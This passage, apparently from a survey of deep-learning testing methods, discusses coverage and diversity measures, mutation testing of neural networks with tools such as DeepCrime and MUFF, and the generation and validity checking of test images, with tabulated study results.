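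To check that geometric diversity reflects real variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues started with sets of 100 images from one class and replaced some of them in steps until each set contained all ten classes. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A measure based on how well the images compress together hardly changed, and it took about an hour to compute for each set.

### Which scores go with more faults

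Aghababaeyan and colleagues then asked whether more diverse test sets reveal more faults. They grouped misclassified images by their VGG-16 features, true class and predicted class, and counted each group as one fault, because a hundred misclassified images may have the same cause. Each of their six combinations of network and dataset had between 85 and 187 faults.

As a check, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks and retrained the network on 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The difference suggests that the grouping is not arbitrary. The gains on other groups are harder to interpret because the original network had misclassified all of these images, so any retrained network might get some of them right by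 chance.

For each network, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They correlated each measure with the number of faults found separately for each size, so the number of images could not affect the result. The table shows in how many of the 30 settings each measure had a positive, statistically significant correlation with faults.

| Measure | Settings (of 30) |
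|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

With 30 settings and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result, so both kinds of surprise coverage did slightly better than chance at best. Geometric diversity correlated with faults consistently but not strongly. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 in the 20 settings for four of the networks.

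The success of geometric diversity also calls for caution because VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the groups of misclassified images. A test set spread widely over these features may include images from more groups just because the same features define them. To check a related problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, including correctly classified ones, in the same way. In eight settings, test sets with images from more of these general groups did not contain significantly more faults. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. The success of geometric diversity also depends on how they count faults. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images.

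Abbasishahkoo and colleagues counted faults the same way but got what looks like the opposite result for surprise coverage. In all eight of their combinations of network and dataset, input distribution coverage and both versions of surprise coverage had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the share of faults detected. But they deliberately varied the size of their test sets until the smallest found almost no faults and the largest found almost all, so these correlations probably reflect size more than anything else.

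The results also show why no fixed score can serve as a target. Test sets that found nearly every fault had a distance-based surprise coverage below 0.4 on two networks, below 0.7 on five others and close to 1 on the last. Testing until coverage reached 80% would require far too many tests for most of the networks.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore fit a separate curve for each network. They draw many subsets of the training data, record each subset's score and the share of faults it finds, and fit the curve to these results. They then use the curve to predict what share of the faults a new, unlabelled test set would find. The typical prediction error was 0.17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 0.18 for input distribution coverage, so a test set predicted to find 70% of the faults might easily find 53% or 87%. Predictions from likelihood-based surprise coverage were much worse.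 A score based on mutants of the network had a typical error of 0.09.

Input distribution coverage underestimated the faults found on all eight. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest this is because correctly classified images also raise the score, and a network classifies more of its training images correctly than its test images.

The predictions also assume that the test data resembles the training data. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues checked a prediction, they counted only faults that they had found in the training data and that at least one image in the full test set could reveal. A fault that occurs only in conditions missing from both sets would not affect the predicted figure or the actual one.

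### The operational design domain

Whether a condition is missing depends on the system's *operational design domain*, the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work. For a self-driving car, the domain might include snow and city streets but exclude flooded roads. If neither the training images nor the test images show snow, both sets are missing a condition the car is meant to handle.

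Surprise coverage can still be high without snowy roads, because other unusual images can fill the buckets. If the tester adds snowy roads, their surprise may exceed the upper limit, and they then fall outside every bucket and add nothing to the coverage. Input distribution coverage can also reach 100% without snow, because an autoencoder trained without snowy images has nothing from which to learn a variable for snow. Its detector may even discard snowy images as unlike the training data. Geometric diversity may well rise when the tester adds snow, since VGG-16 was trained on a far wider range of pictures, but the score for a test set without snow doesn't show that anything is missing.

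Combinatorial coverage reveals the gap if the tester takes the factors from the operational design domain. In the example with five factors, 12 of the 90 pairs involve snow, so a test set without snow can cover at most 87% of the pairs, and the tester can see from the list of missing pairs that snow is absent.

A generic method cannot supply the list of factors and their values, because neither the model nor the data specifies where the system will be used. People who know the application have to choose the factors, decide where one value ends and the next begins (for example, how much rain counts as heavy), and rule out combinations that cannot occur. Somebody also has to record the value of each factor for every image. With five factors and 10,000 images, that means 50,000 entries by hand, unless the camera or a simulator records them automatically.

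The list is also limited by what its writers know. If nobody thinks of low sun reflected from a wet road, a test set can cover every combination without including it. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) recommends using tests from a latent space alongside tests that experts design, to find defects the experts might miss. Its method detected the faults that the researchers had planted in a model. Surprise adequacy can also help once a system is in use, because an engineer who looks through the most surprising camera images may recognise a condition that belongs on the list.

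## Planting faults to grade a test set

Coverage of neurons or inputs is at best an indirect sign that a test set would catch a fault. *Mutation testing* is more direct: the tester plants faults and counts how many the tests detect. In ordinary software, a tool makes many mutants of a program, each with one small change. Take the program that brakes if there is an obstacle and the car is moving, and a mutant that replaces "and" with "or". A test with an obstacle and a moving car does not detect the mutant, because both versions brake. A test with an obstacle and a stationary car does, because only the mutant brakes. The *mutation score* of a test set is

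(number of mutants detected) / (number of mutants).

A test set that detects 45 of 60 mutants scores 75%, and the tester can use the other 15 to see where to add tests. Some mutants behave like the original on every input. No test can detect these, so the tester has to find them and exclude them from the score.

The score is useful only if tests that detect planted faults also detect real ones. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described a "coupling effect": tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors, they argued, will also catch more complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites strong evidence for the effect in ordinary software, including a study of production systems at Google.

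### Faults before and after training

Developers can make mistakes in a model's training data or training program. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines eight operators, or rules for making mutants, that alter the data or the program before the model is retrained. Because retraining is slow, it also defines eight operators that alter the weights or structure of the finished model.

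Ma and colleagues designed these operators to grade test data, not to imitate human mistakes. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) wanted mutants that do imitate them, so they used three catalogues of real deep-learning faults that other studies had compiled from Stack Overflow and GitHub. The most comprehensive catalogue also draws on interviews with developers and lists 92 types of fault. Humbatova and colleagues left out faults that crash the program, since any test would detect those, and derived 35 operators from the rest. Their tool implements 24 of them, all applied before training. Ten of the other 11 change the network's layers, which can force further changes to the network or make it crash.

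| Applied | Operator | What it does | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Change labels | Gives some training examples a wrong label | Both |
| | Remove data | Deletes part of the training data | Both |
| | Unbalance data | Deletes examples of classes that are already rare | DeepCrime |
| | Change loss function | Makes training minimise a different measure of error | DeepCrime |
| | Remove layer | Deletes a layer from the network's design | DeepMutation |
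| After training | Fuzz weights | Adds random noise to some weights | DeepMutation |
| | Block neuron | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero | DeepMutation |
| | Switch neurons | Swaps two neurons in the same layer | DeepMutation |

Many operators have a setting, such as the percentage of data to delete. DeepCrime first tries the most drastic setting, then repeatedly halves the range to find the mildest change that still has a detectable effect.

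### When a difference counts as detection

In ordinary software, one different output is enough to detect a mutant. By that standard, a correct network trained a second time would count as a detected mutant, because the two copies will give different outputs for some images. With 10,000 test images, almost every mutant would count as detected and almost every test set would score 100%.

Large test sets detect mutants too easily, so Ma and colleagues made the score finer by counting the classes affected in each mutant. A test set gets credit for a class if the mutant misclassifies at least one image of that class that the original classified correctly. With two mutants and ten classes, a test set that gets credit for three classes in one mutant and five in the other scores 8/20, or 40%. But each comparison still uses one trained mutant and one trained original, so the score cannot distinguish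 the effect of the planted fault from chance variation between training runs.

Humbatova and colleagues instead use a statistical rule that Jahangirova and Tonella proposed. They train the original and the mutant 20 times each and compare the two sets of accuracies. The mutant counts as detected only if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and Cohen's d is at least 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between the two mean accuracies divided by their standard deviation across trainings.

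Five trainings of each program are enough to show how the rule works.

| Program | Accuracy in five trainings (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.9, 99.1, 99.0, 99.2, 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Mutant A | 98.8, 99.0, 98.7, 98.9, 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Mutant B | 98.4, 98.2, 98.5, 98.6, 98.3 | 98.4 |

The standard deviation is 0.158 in each row. Mutant A has a d of 0.1/0.158 = 0.63, which is large enough, but a t-test gives p = 0.35. Chance alone would often produce such a difference, so mutant A does not count as detected. Mutant B does, with a d of 3.8 and a p of about 0.0003. A tester who trained each program only once might have compared the original's 98.8% with mutant A's 99.1% and concluded that the fault had improved the model.

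The verdict also depends on the number of trainings. If 30 trainings gave mutant A the same mean and spread, p would fall to about 0.02 and the mutant would count as detected. With 1,000 trainings of each program, a difference of only 0.02 percentage points would be significant, but d would be 0.13, which is below the minimum, so the mutant would not count as detected. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that even statistical rules can give inconsistent verdicts. It proposes a Bayesian method, which gave more consistent verdicts on three models and eight operators.

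Changing a network after training also produces random results, because the tool picks at random which weights or neurons to alter. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, tested DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, on a digit classifier. They made 20 mutants of the same trained network, using the operator that inverts neurons' activations. For 99.97% of the training images, some mutants gave the right answer and others a wrong one. In one example, two such mutants differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points.

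### The training data as a yardstick

DeepCrime's score for an operator is the share of its settings that the test set detects, counting only settings that the training data can also detect. Humbatova and colleagues use the training data as the yardstick because a model is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. Suppose the training data reveals the damage once the tool deletes 5% of the examples, while the test set reveals it only from 25%. The tool can delete at most 99%, so the score is

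(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79.

The test set's overall score is the average over all operators.

This criterion can leave dangerous faults out of the score by counting them as undetectable. If the training data contains no snow, for example, a planted fault that does harm only in snow is excluded.

The rule also compares average accuracy over the whole test set, so adding tests can hide a fault and, as with NLC, lower the test set's score. Suppose a mutant lowers accuracy on 100 night images from 90% to 80%. The tester then adds 9,900 daytime images, on which the original model and the mutant are both 99% accurate. The mutant now lowers overall accuracy only from 98.91% to 98.81%. If accuracy typically varies by 0.3 points between trainings, d is 0.33 and the mutant no longer counts as detected.

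### Separating strong test sets from weak ones

Humbatova and colleagues tried DeepCrime on five systems, which recognise digits, identify speakers, recommend films, steer a simulated car and estimate where a person is looking. They tested 670 operator settings and trained a model 20 times for each, or 13,400 times in all. Two of the 20 operators that applied to these systems never produced a detectable mutant.

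A mutant counted as trivial if, on average, at least 90% of the training inputs exposed it. Only 13 settings produced trivial mutants, and 12 of these changed the loss function. Redundant mutants were more common. A mutant is redundant if the inputs that expose some harder mutant also expose it, so detecting it adds to the score without showing anything new about the tests. Of 280 detectable mutants, 113 (40%) were redundant, though 30 of these were redundant only because of a single very hard mutant of the steering network.

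The researchers then checked whether the score drops when the test set is weaker. For the two classifiers, they weakened it by keeping only inputs on which the model was fully confident, which left 4,813 of the 10,000 digits. For the steering and gaze models, they removed the inputs on which the trained copies of the model varied least. DeepMutation++ could not run on the film recommender.

| System | DeepMutation++, weak set | DeepMutation++, strong set | DeepCrime, weak set | DeepCrime, strong set |
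|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Speakers | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Steering | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Gaze | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

DeepCrime separates the strong test set from the weak one far better than DeepMutation++ does, but the two tools calculated their scores differently, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues later scored both tools by DeepCrime's rules. On average over the same four systems, the score fell by 17% from the strong set to the weak one with DeepMutation++ and by 52% with DeepCrime.

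With their own tool, MUFF, it fell by 77%, although MUFF changes only finished weights. It replaces a weight w with

w × (1 − λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and searches for a small λ that still has a detectable effect. Kim and colleagues think that DeepMutation++ does worse because many of its changes are so drastic that any test set detects them. Mutants made after training can therefore be sensitive to test quality if the damage is mild enough.

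However, the weak test sets for the classifiers lacked borderline images, and slight damage to a model changes its answers on those images first. The experiments therefore show that the score falls when a test set is too easy, but not that it falls when a condition such as snow is missing. The earlier evidence for DeepMutation is even weaker. Ma and colleagues found that balanced test sets always scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class, but their score counts classes, so it favours balanced sets regardless of the mutants.

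### Whether mutants behave like real faults

Deriving operators from real faults does not guarantee that the mutants behave like them. In their 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with 86 real faults, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. For each fault, they had a faulty and a corrected version of the model, and they made mutants of the corrected one with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained each version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the mutant or the real fault. If these shares are p(t) for the mutant and q(t) for the real fault, the overlap between the two is

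Σ min(p(t), q(t)) / Σ max(p(t), q(t)),

where the sums run over all test inputs t. Suppose three images expose the real fault in 100%, 60% and 0% of trainings, and the mutant in 40%, 60% and 80%. The overlap is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.42.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median overlap, or tied for it, on 64 of the 86 faults. But the overlap was low, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators and below 0.20 for DeepMutation++. Both tools imitated faults in training data less well than faults in programs, which is a serious limitation for models whose behaviour comes mainly from data.

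Ahmed and colleagues also measured coupling, the share of the test inputs exposing a mutant that also expose the real fault. It was above 0.5 for most of DeepCrime's operators. High coupling is easier to achieve, because a real fault that makes half of all answers wrong will be exposed by about half the inputs that expose any mutant, however unrealistic the mutant is.

The real faults may not be typical either, because researchers can study only those they can reproduce. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) reproduced only about half of the faults they considered from existing collections.

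A later study weakens the evidence for the advantage of retrained mutants. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) presents a tool that predicts how a training fault would change a model's weights, and compares it with random weight changes of the same size. On 12 real faults, the median overlap was 0.181 for the tool, 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.117 for the random changes and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. The tool was significantly better only than DeepMutation++. Twelve faults are too few to be conclusive, but DeepCrime's median is barely above that of random changes. Much of a mutant's resemblance to a real fault may come simply from doing a similar amount of damage.

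Whether mutants need to be realistic depends on what they are for. An unrealistic mutant can still show that a test set is too easy. In the study by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, a mutant-based score was a better predictor of the share of faults found than surprise or latent-space coverage. Realism is essential when mutants replace real faults in experiments. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), for example, uses DeepCrime's mutants to evaluate tools that locate and repair faults.

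A mutant that is hard to detect is not necessarily realistic. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, measured both qualities on three collections of faults. Between 19% and about 25% of mutants were above the median on both. If the two qualities were unrelated, the expected share would be 25%.

### Models too expensive to retrain

Retraining is slow even for small networks. Kim and colleagues measured an average of 5.7 hours per mutant for DeepCrime, compared with under six minutes for MUFF and 23 seconds for DeepMutation++. If a model takes a week to train, testing a single mutant by DeepCrime's rule takes 40 weeks of computing, because the rule requires training the original and the mutant 20 times each.

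Making fewer mutants helps, but it makes little difference to a developer who lacks the resources to retrain even one. Ahmed and Makedonski dropped operator settings that rarely produced mutants that were both realistic and hard to detect. On a fourth collection of faults, this cut the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194, but raised the share with both qualities only from 22.1% to 26.6%.

TensorMutation avoids retraining at test time, but training and evaluating it first required 25,252 pairs of original and mutant networks, produced from 71 small classifiers. On nine networks it had not seen, it predicted the real weight changes poorly, with a median error slightly larger than if it had predicted no change. Extending it to large models would require either thousands of retrained large mutants or evidence that what it learns from small networks also applies to large ones.

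The remaining option is to change the weights after training. Kim and colleagues started from 20 trained copies of each original, which also takes too much computation for a large model, but a tester could apply the same operators repeatedly to the one model that a manufacturer will install. This would show whether the test set detects slight damage to that model, but would provide little evidence about whether it would expose mislabelled or missing training data.

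## Generating new test inputs and keeping them valid

When a coverage or mutation score shows that a test set is weak, the tester needs more tests. Collecting and labelling new images is expensive, so researchers have built many programs that make test images automatically, usually by altering images that already have labels.

### The generating loop

Most of these programs repeat the same steps:

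1. Take a seed, which is an image that the model classifies correctly, such as a 5 from MNIST.
2. Change it.
3. Run the model on the changed image.
4. Check the answer. The program assumes that the image still shows a 5, so any other answer counts as a failure.
5. If the model answered correctly, keep the changed image as a new seed if it raises coverage or brings the model nearer to a wrong answer.
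6. Stop when coverage reaches a target or the time runs out.

Guo and colleagues describe this loop for coverage-guided tools, which also use the coverage score to choose which seed to change next. The tools differ mainly in how they change the image.

### Following the gradient

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, relies on the fact that a program can calculate a network's gradient. The gradient gives, for every pixel, how much a small change to that pixel would raise or lower some chosen quantity. DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task, because it uses their disagreement as its oracle. If networks A and B both put an image x in class c, the tool tries to increase

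A_c(x) − λ₁B_c(x) + λ₂a(n, x),

where A_c and B_c are the scores that the networks give to class c, and a(n, x) is the activation of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. Raising A's score while lowering B's pushes the networks towards disagreement, and raising a(n, x) increases neuron coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Suppose that brightening one pixel by one unit would raise A's score by 0.2 and B's by 0.5. With λ₁ at 1 and λ₂ at 0, the gradient for that pixel is −0.3, so the tool darkens it. It does the same for every pixel at once, then recalculates the gradient and takes another step.

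DeepXplore changes all pixels by the same amount under its lighting constraint and only a small patch of the image under its occlusion constraint. Pei and colleagues report that it found thousands of errors in their 15 networks, which had 132,057 neurons in total. In one case, a driving network steered towards a guard rail. Retraining the networks on the generated tests raised their accuracy by up to 3%.

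### Random changes

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer for ordinary software keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them again. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapts this to neural networks by tracking activations instead of code. It keeps an input if the activations it produces are far enough from those of every input already kept, and it checks this with an approximate nearest-neighbour search to save time.

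According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the fuzzing tool TensorFuzz did better than random search on three known problems. It found inputs that made badly designed networks output "not a number", inputs for which a network gave a different output from a compressed copy of itself, and undesirable behaviour in a language model that writes one character at a time. Fuzzing suits the numerical errors particularly well because "not a number" is wrong for any input, so the tester needs neither a label nor a realistic image.

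*DeepHunter* (2018), the tool that Yan and colleagues compared with PGD, looks for wrong answers, so its random changes must preserve the image's meaning. It can use any of six coverage criteria to decide which changed images to keep. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also limits how many pixels may change and by how much. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) adds that DeepHunter works on ImageNet networks, which are far larger than digit classifiers.

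### Solving for an input

Random changes to inputs may never meet a particular coverage goal, whereas *concolic testing* (from "concrete" and "symbolic") calculates an input that meets it. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* introduced the method for neural networks with a tool called DeepConcolic. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the tool runs the network on actual inputs, ranks the unmet goals, and then uses symbolic analysis to find inputs that meet them.

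Take the earlier network with three neurons, and suppose that the tests so far are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither activates h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The tester asks for the input closest to (1, 0) that gives h₃ a value of at least 0.1 and leaves the other two neurons as they are:

minimise d, subject to |x₁ − 1| ≤ d, |x₂| ≤ d, x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.1 and x₁ − x₂ > 0.

The answer is (1.05, 0.05), which changes each number by only 0.05. A solver finds it quickly because all the conditions are linear. In a deeper network, the conditions stay linear if each earlier neuron is kept on or off, as it is for the seed. The solver then misses any input that activates a different combination of those neurons.

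The DeepConcolic paper reports high coverage, but a later comparison was less favourable. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) ran DeepConcolic on four digit classifiers from a single seed, with a 12-hour limit. DeepConcolic's tests reached neuron coverage of 55.8% to 64.6%. DeepXplore reached 55.8% to 79.1% on the same networks, though it had the advantage of 500 seeds.

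### Changing features instead of pixels

Small pixel changes produce near copies of the seed. To draw the same digit in different handwriting, or a dog in another pose, a program has to change many pixels in a coordinated way. Generative models, such as the variational autoencoder (VAE), can do this because they build a whole image from a list of latent variables. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs an image generator with a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

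Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, wrote a search program that works with all three. It starts from latent variables whose image the classifier gets right, and makes 25 variations by adding small random numbers to them. It then scores each resulting image x by

fitness(x) = p_c(x) − max p_i(x),

where p_c is the classifier's score for the expected class and the maximum is over all other classes. If the classifier gives a 5 a score of 0.7 and its next choice, a 3, a score of 0.2, the fitness is 0.5. If the scores move to 0.40 and 0.45, the fitness is −0.05, the classifier has made a mistake, and the search stops. Until then, the program keeps the ten variations with the lowest fitness, mixes their latent variables to produce new ones, adds more random numbers and tries again, for up to 250 rounds. When a round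 brings no improvement, it doubles the size of the random changes. It also keeps the latent variables within their usual range, because extreme values tend to produce meaningless images.

Maryam and colleagues tested the three generative models on five tasks. With the larger of two initial step sizes, the search found a misclassified image for at least 97% of the usable seeds in each of the 15 combinations of model and task. Images that a classifier gets "wrong" are evidently easy to find, so the value of these tools depends on what the images show.

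### Images without a right answer

A program can alter an image so much that it no longer has a right answer, as happened with the blank white road scenes. A failure recorded on such an image is not evidence that the model is faulty.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. The input need not be realistic, so a crudely edited photograph of a dog is valid for an animal classifier if people can still recognise the dog. Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs, as a square-root function does when it raises an error for a negative number, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still outputs an animal label.

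A generated image can be valid but belong to a different class from its seed. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and a search in latent space can turn a 5 into a clear 6. If the test still expects the seed's label, it will count a correct prediction as a failure. A recorded failure is therefore genuine only if the image is valid and still belongs to the seed's class.

### Using a second model to check validity

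Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier to check whether generated images were valid. Such a VAE reconstructs images like its training data well and others badly. They counted an image as invalid if its reconstruction was worse than a threshold, which they chose to best separate digits from pictures of clothing, and house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. They then checked the output of three tools, DeepXplore, DeepConcolic and DLFuzz (a gradient-based tool that needs only one network), on four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers.

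On average, the VAE judged 42% of the generated tests invalid, but the figure varied widely with the type of change. On all four digit classifiers, more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests were invalid when it covered part of the image with a patch, but fewer than 1% were invalid when it changed several small squares. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid.

Invalid tests can also inflate coverage. On the smallest digit network, DeepXplore's valid tests reached 38.5% neuron coverage, and adding the invalid ones raised this to 55.8%. Dola and colleagues report that invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of their comparisons. That figure is somewhat high because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. Excluding those comparisons, the share is just under 60%. Even that share shows that rewarding a tool for coverage does little to keep it from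 generating meaningless images.

To fix this, they added the VAE's estimate of validity to the quantity that DeepXplore maximizes. With 200 seeds per network, the modified tool produced 191 valid tests for the four networks that classify digits, while the original produced 36. For the house-number classifiers, the counts were 141 and 85. The total running time was about the same.

However, the same VAE both guided the search and checked the results. When Dola and colleagues checked tests from the existing tools with a different generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected all of DLFuzz's tests for the digit classifiers, while the VAE had rejected fewer than half. The 42% therefore depends partly on which model checks the tests, and only people can determine which model is more accurate.

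### What people made of the images

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing site whether generated test inputs were valid. The inputs came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and three tools that do not work on pixels directly. Of these three, Sinvad changes one latent variable of a generative model at a time, Feature Perturbations alters activations in the generative model's first layers, and DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and alters the shape of the lines.

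Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified digits and 100 misclassified house numbers from seeds showing a 5, and 20 misclassified ImageNet pictures from seeds showing a pizza. DeepJanus could not handle ImageNet because the researchers found no suitable way to draw such complex pictures. Two people looked at each image and either chose its class or said it did not belong to the task. The table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid. The "label kept" columns give the percentage of valid images that still belonged to the seed's class.

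| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

Sinvad's house-number images show most clearly that a generated image can be recognisable but lose its original label. People recognised a number in 90% of them, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5, so about one in twelve recorded failures was genuine. DLFuzz produced the highest share of valid images on all three datasets because its changes are barely visible, but this also means its images add little to the seeds.

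These percentages exclude images on which the two people disagreed, probably the most ambiguous ones. They rarely disagreed about digits, but they disagreed about 24% to 32% of each tool's house numbers. If a house number counts as valid only when both people accepted it, the valid share falls to between 46% and 70%, depending on the tool. On ImageNet, both people accepted only six of Sinvad's 20 pictures.

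### Automatic checks against human judgement

Having people check every image defeats the purpose of automatic generation, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks. One was the VAE method of Dola and colleagues. The other, SelfOracle, also uses a VAE but sets its threshold from the training data alone, so it needs no examples of invalid images. The two checks gave the same answer as people 78% of the time, averaged over the three datasets, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match.

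The counts in their results suggest that both methods did worse than accepting every image would have. People agreed on 914 images and called 819 of them valid, so accepting all 914 would have matched people's judgement 90% of the time. SelfOracle matched it for 81% of the images and the method of Dola and colleagues for 70%. SelfOracle rejected 29 of the 95 images that people called invalid, but all 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and it also rejected all 46 valid house numbers from DeepJanus.

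The checks fail because they measure whether an input resembles the training data, not whether it has a right answer. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, and DLFuzz adds faint noise to it. People accepted 99 of DLFuzz's digits, but the method of Dola and colleagues rejected 59 of those. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) similarly argues that generative models represent the features of an image and so filter out small pixel changes. On ImageNet, the checks were too lenient. Its photographs are so varied that a VAE learns to reconstruct almost anything, and both checks accepted all the pictures, including those that people found meaningless.

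Even a perfect validity check would not be enough, because it would accept a 5 that had turned into a 6.

### Whether newer generators do better

Diffusion models produce more convincing pictures than earlier generative models, so they might also produce more valid tests. Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge the images from their search program, again two per image. The table shows how many genuine failures each generative model produced from 100 seeds at the larger step size, counting only valid images that kept their label.

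| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model was clearly better for photographs and worse for digits. Maryam and colleagues used an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, which was originally trained on colour pictures, and they suggest that it adapted poorly to greyscale digits. The problem is probably not diffusion itself, because *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that earlier methods often produced digits that people could not recognise, and that using a diffusion model matched to MNIST made the digits look more natural.

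The improvement takes a lot of computation. The diffusion model needed about 1.9 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, and the GAN needed less than 0.002 seconds. With the diffusion model, a search that tries 25 variations in each of 14 rounds, about the average for this task, takes around 11 minutes per seed.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random search with gradients. Its tool, HyNeA, attaches an extra network to the diffusion model and adjusts it for each test, aiming for an image that looks much like the original but that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet, HyNeA ran the classifier about 25 times per test on average, while Mimicry, a GAN-based tool, needed about 2,500 runs. People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their label, compared with 46% for the diffusion program of Maryam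 and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry.

The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is large, but the study had only 20 usable survey responses. The 46% comes from just four images, because the older diffusion program covered two of the ten classes. Weissl and colleagues also generated road scenes in which a widely used object detector missed or misread its targets. They did not ask people whether those scenes were valid, although the road scenes are the closest case to a safety-critical use.

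A cheaper way to raise validity is to stay near the average image. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, move a GAN's latent variables w towards their average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

A ψ of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and a smaller ψ brings it closer to a typical one. For digits, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of images that people accepted from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25. All of these images had already passed an automatic screening, yet people rejected 14 of the 25 made without the adjustment. Lowering ψ also reduced variety by about a fifth on the researchers' measure. This is a serious drawback when testing a safety-critical system, because the situations missing from a test set are usually atypical.

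*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from written requirements instead of seeds. One example requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the driving network shall not accelerate. The condition becomes the text prompt for a diffusion model, and the rule about accelerating becomes the oracle. Some pictures from an off-the-shelf model showed cars driving the wrong way or a camera at the wrong height, so the researchers trained the model further on road images that met the condition. Using 23 requirements on four datasets, they report realistic and varied tests that revealed faults.

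This method removes the need to assume that a changed image keeps its old label, but the generated image must still match the prompt. If it shows the car in front 30 metres away, too far for the rule to apply, a network that accelerates has not broken the rule. The method also needs someone who knows driving to write the requirements.

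## Choosing which inputs to label when labels are costly

A generator or a fleet of cameras can supply far more images than people can label. Feng, Wan and colleagues note in *DeepGini* (2019) that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A tester with 100,000 unlabelled images and money for 1,000 labels must choose which ones to label. The usual aim is to find as many of the model's errors as possible, as early as possible.

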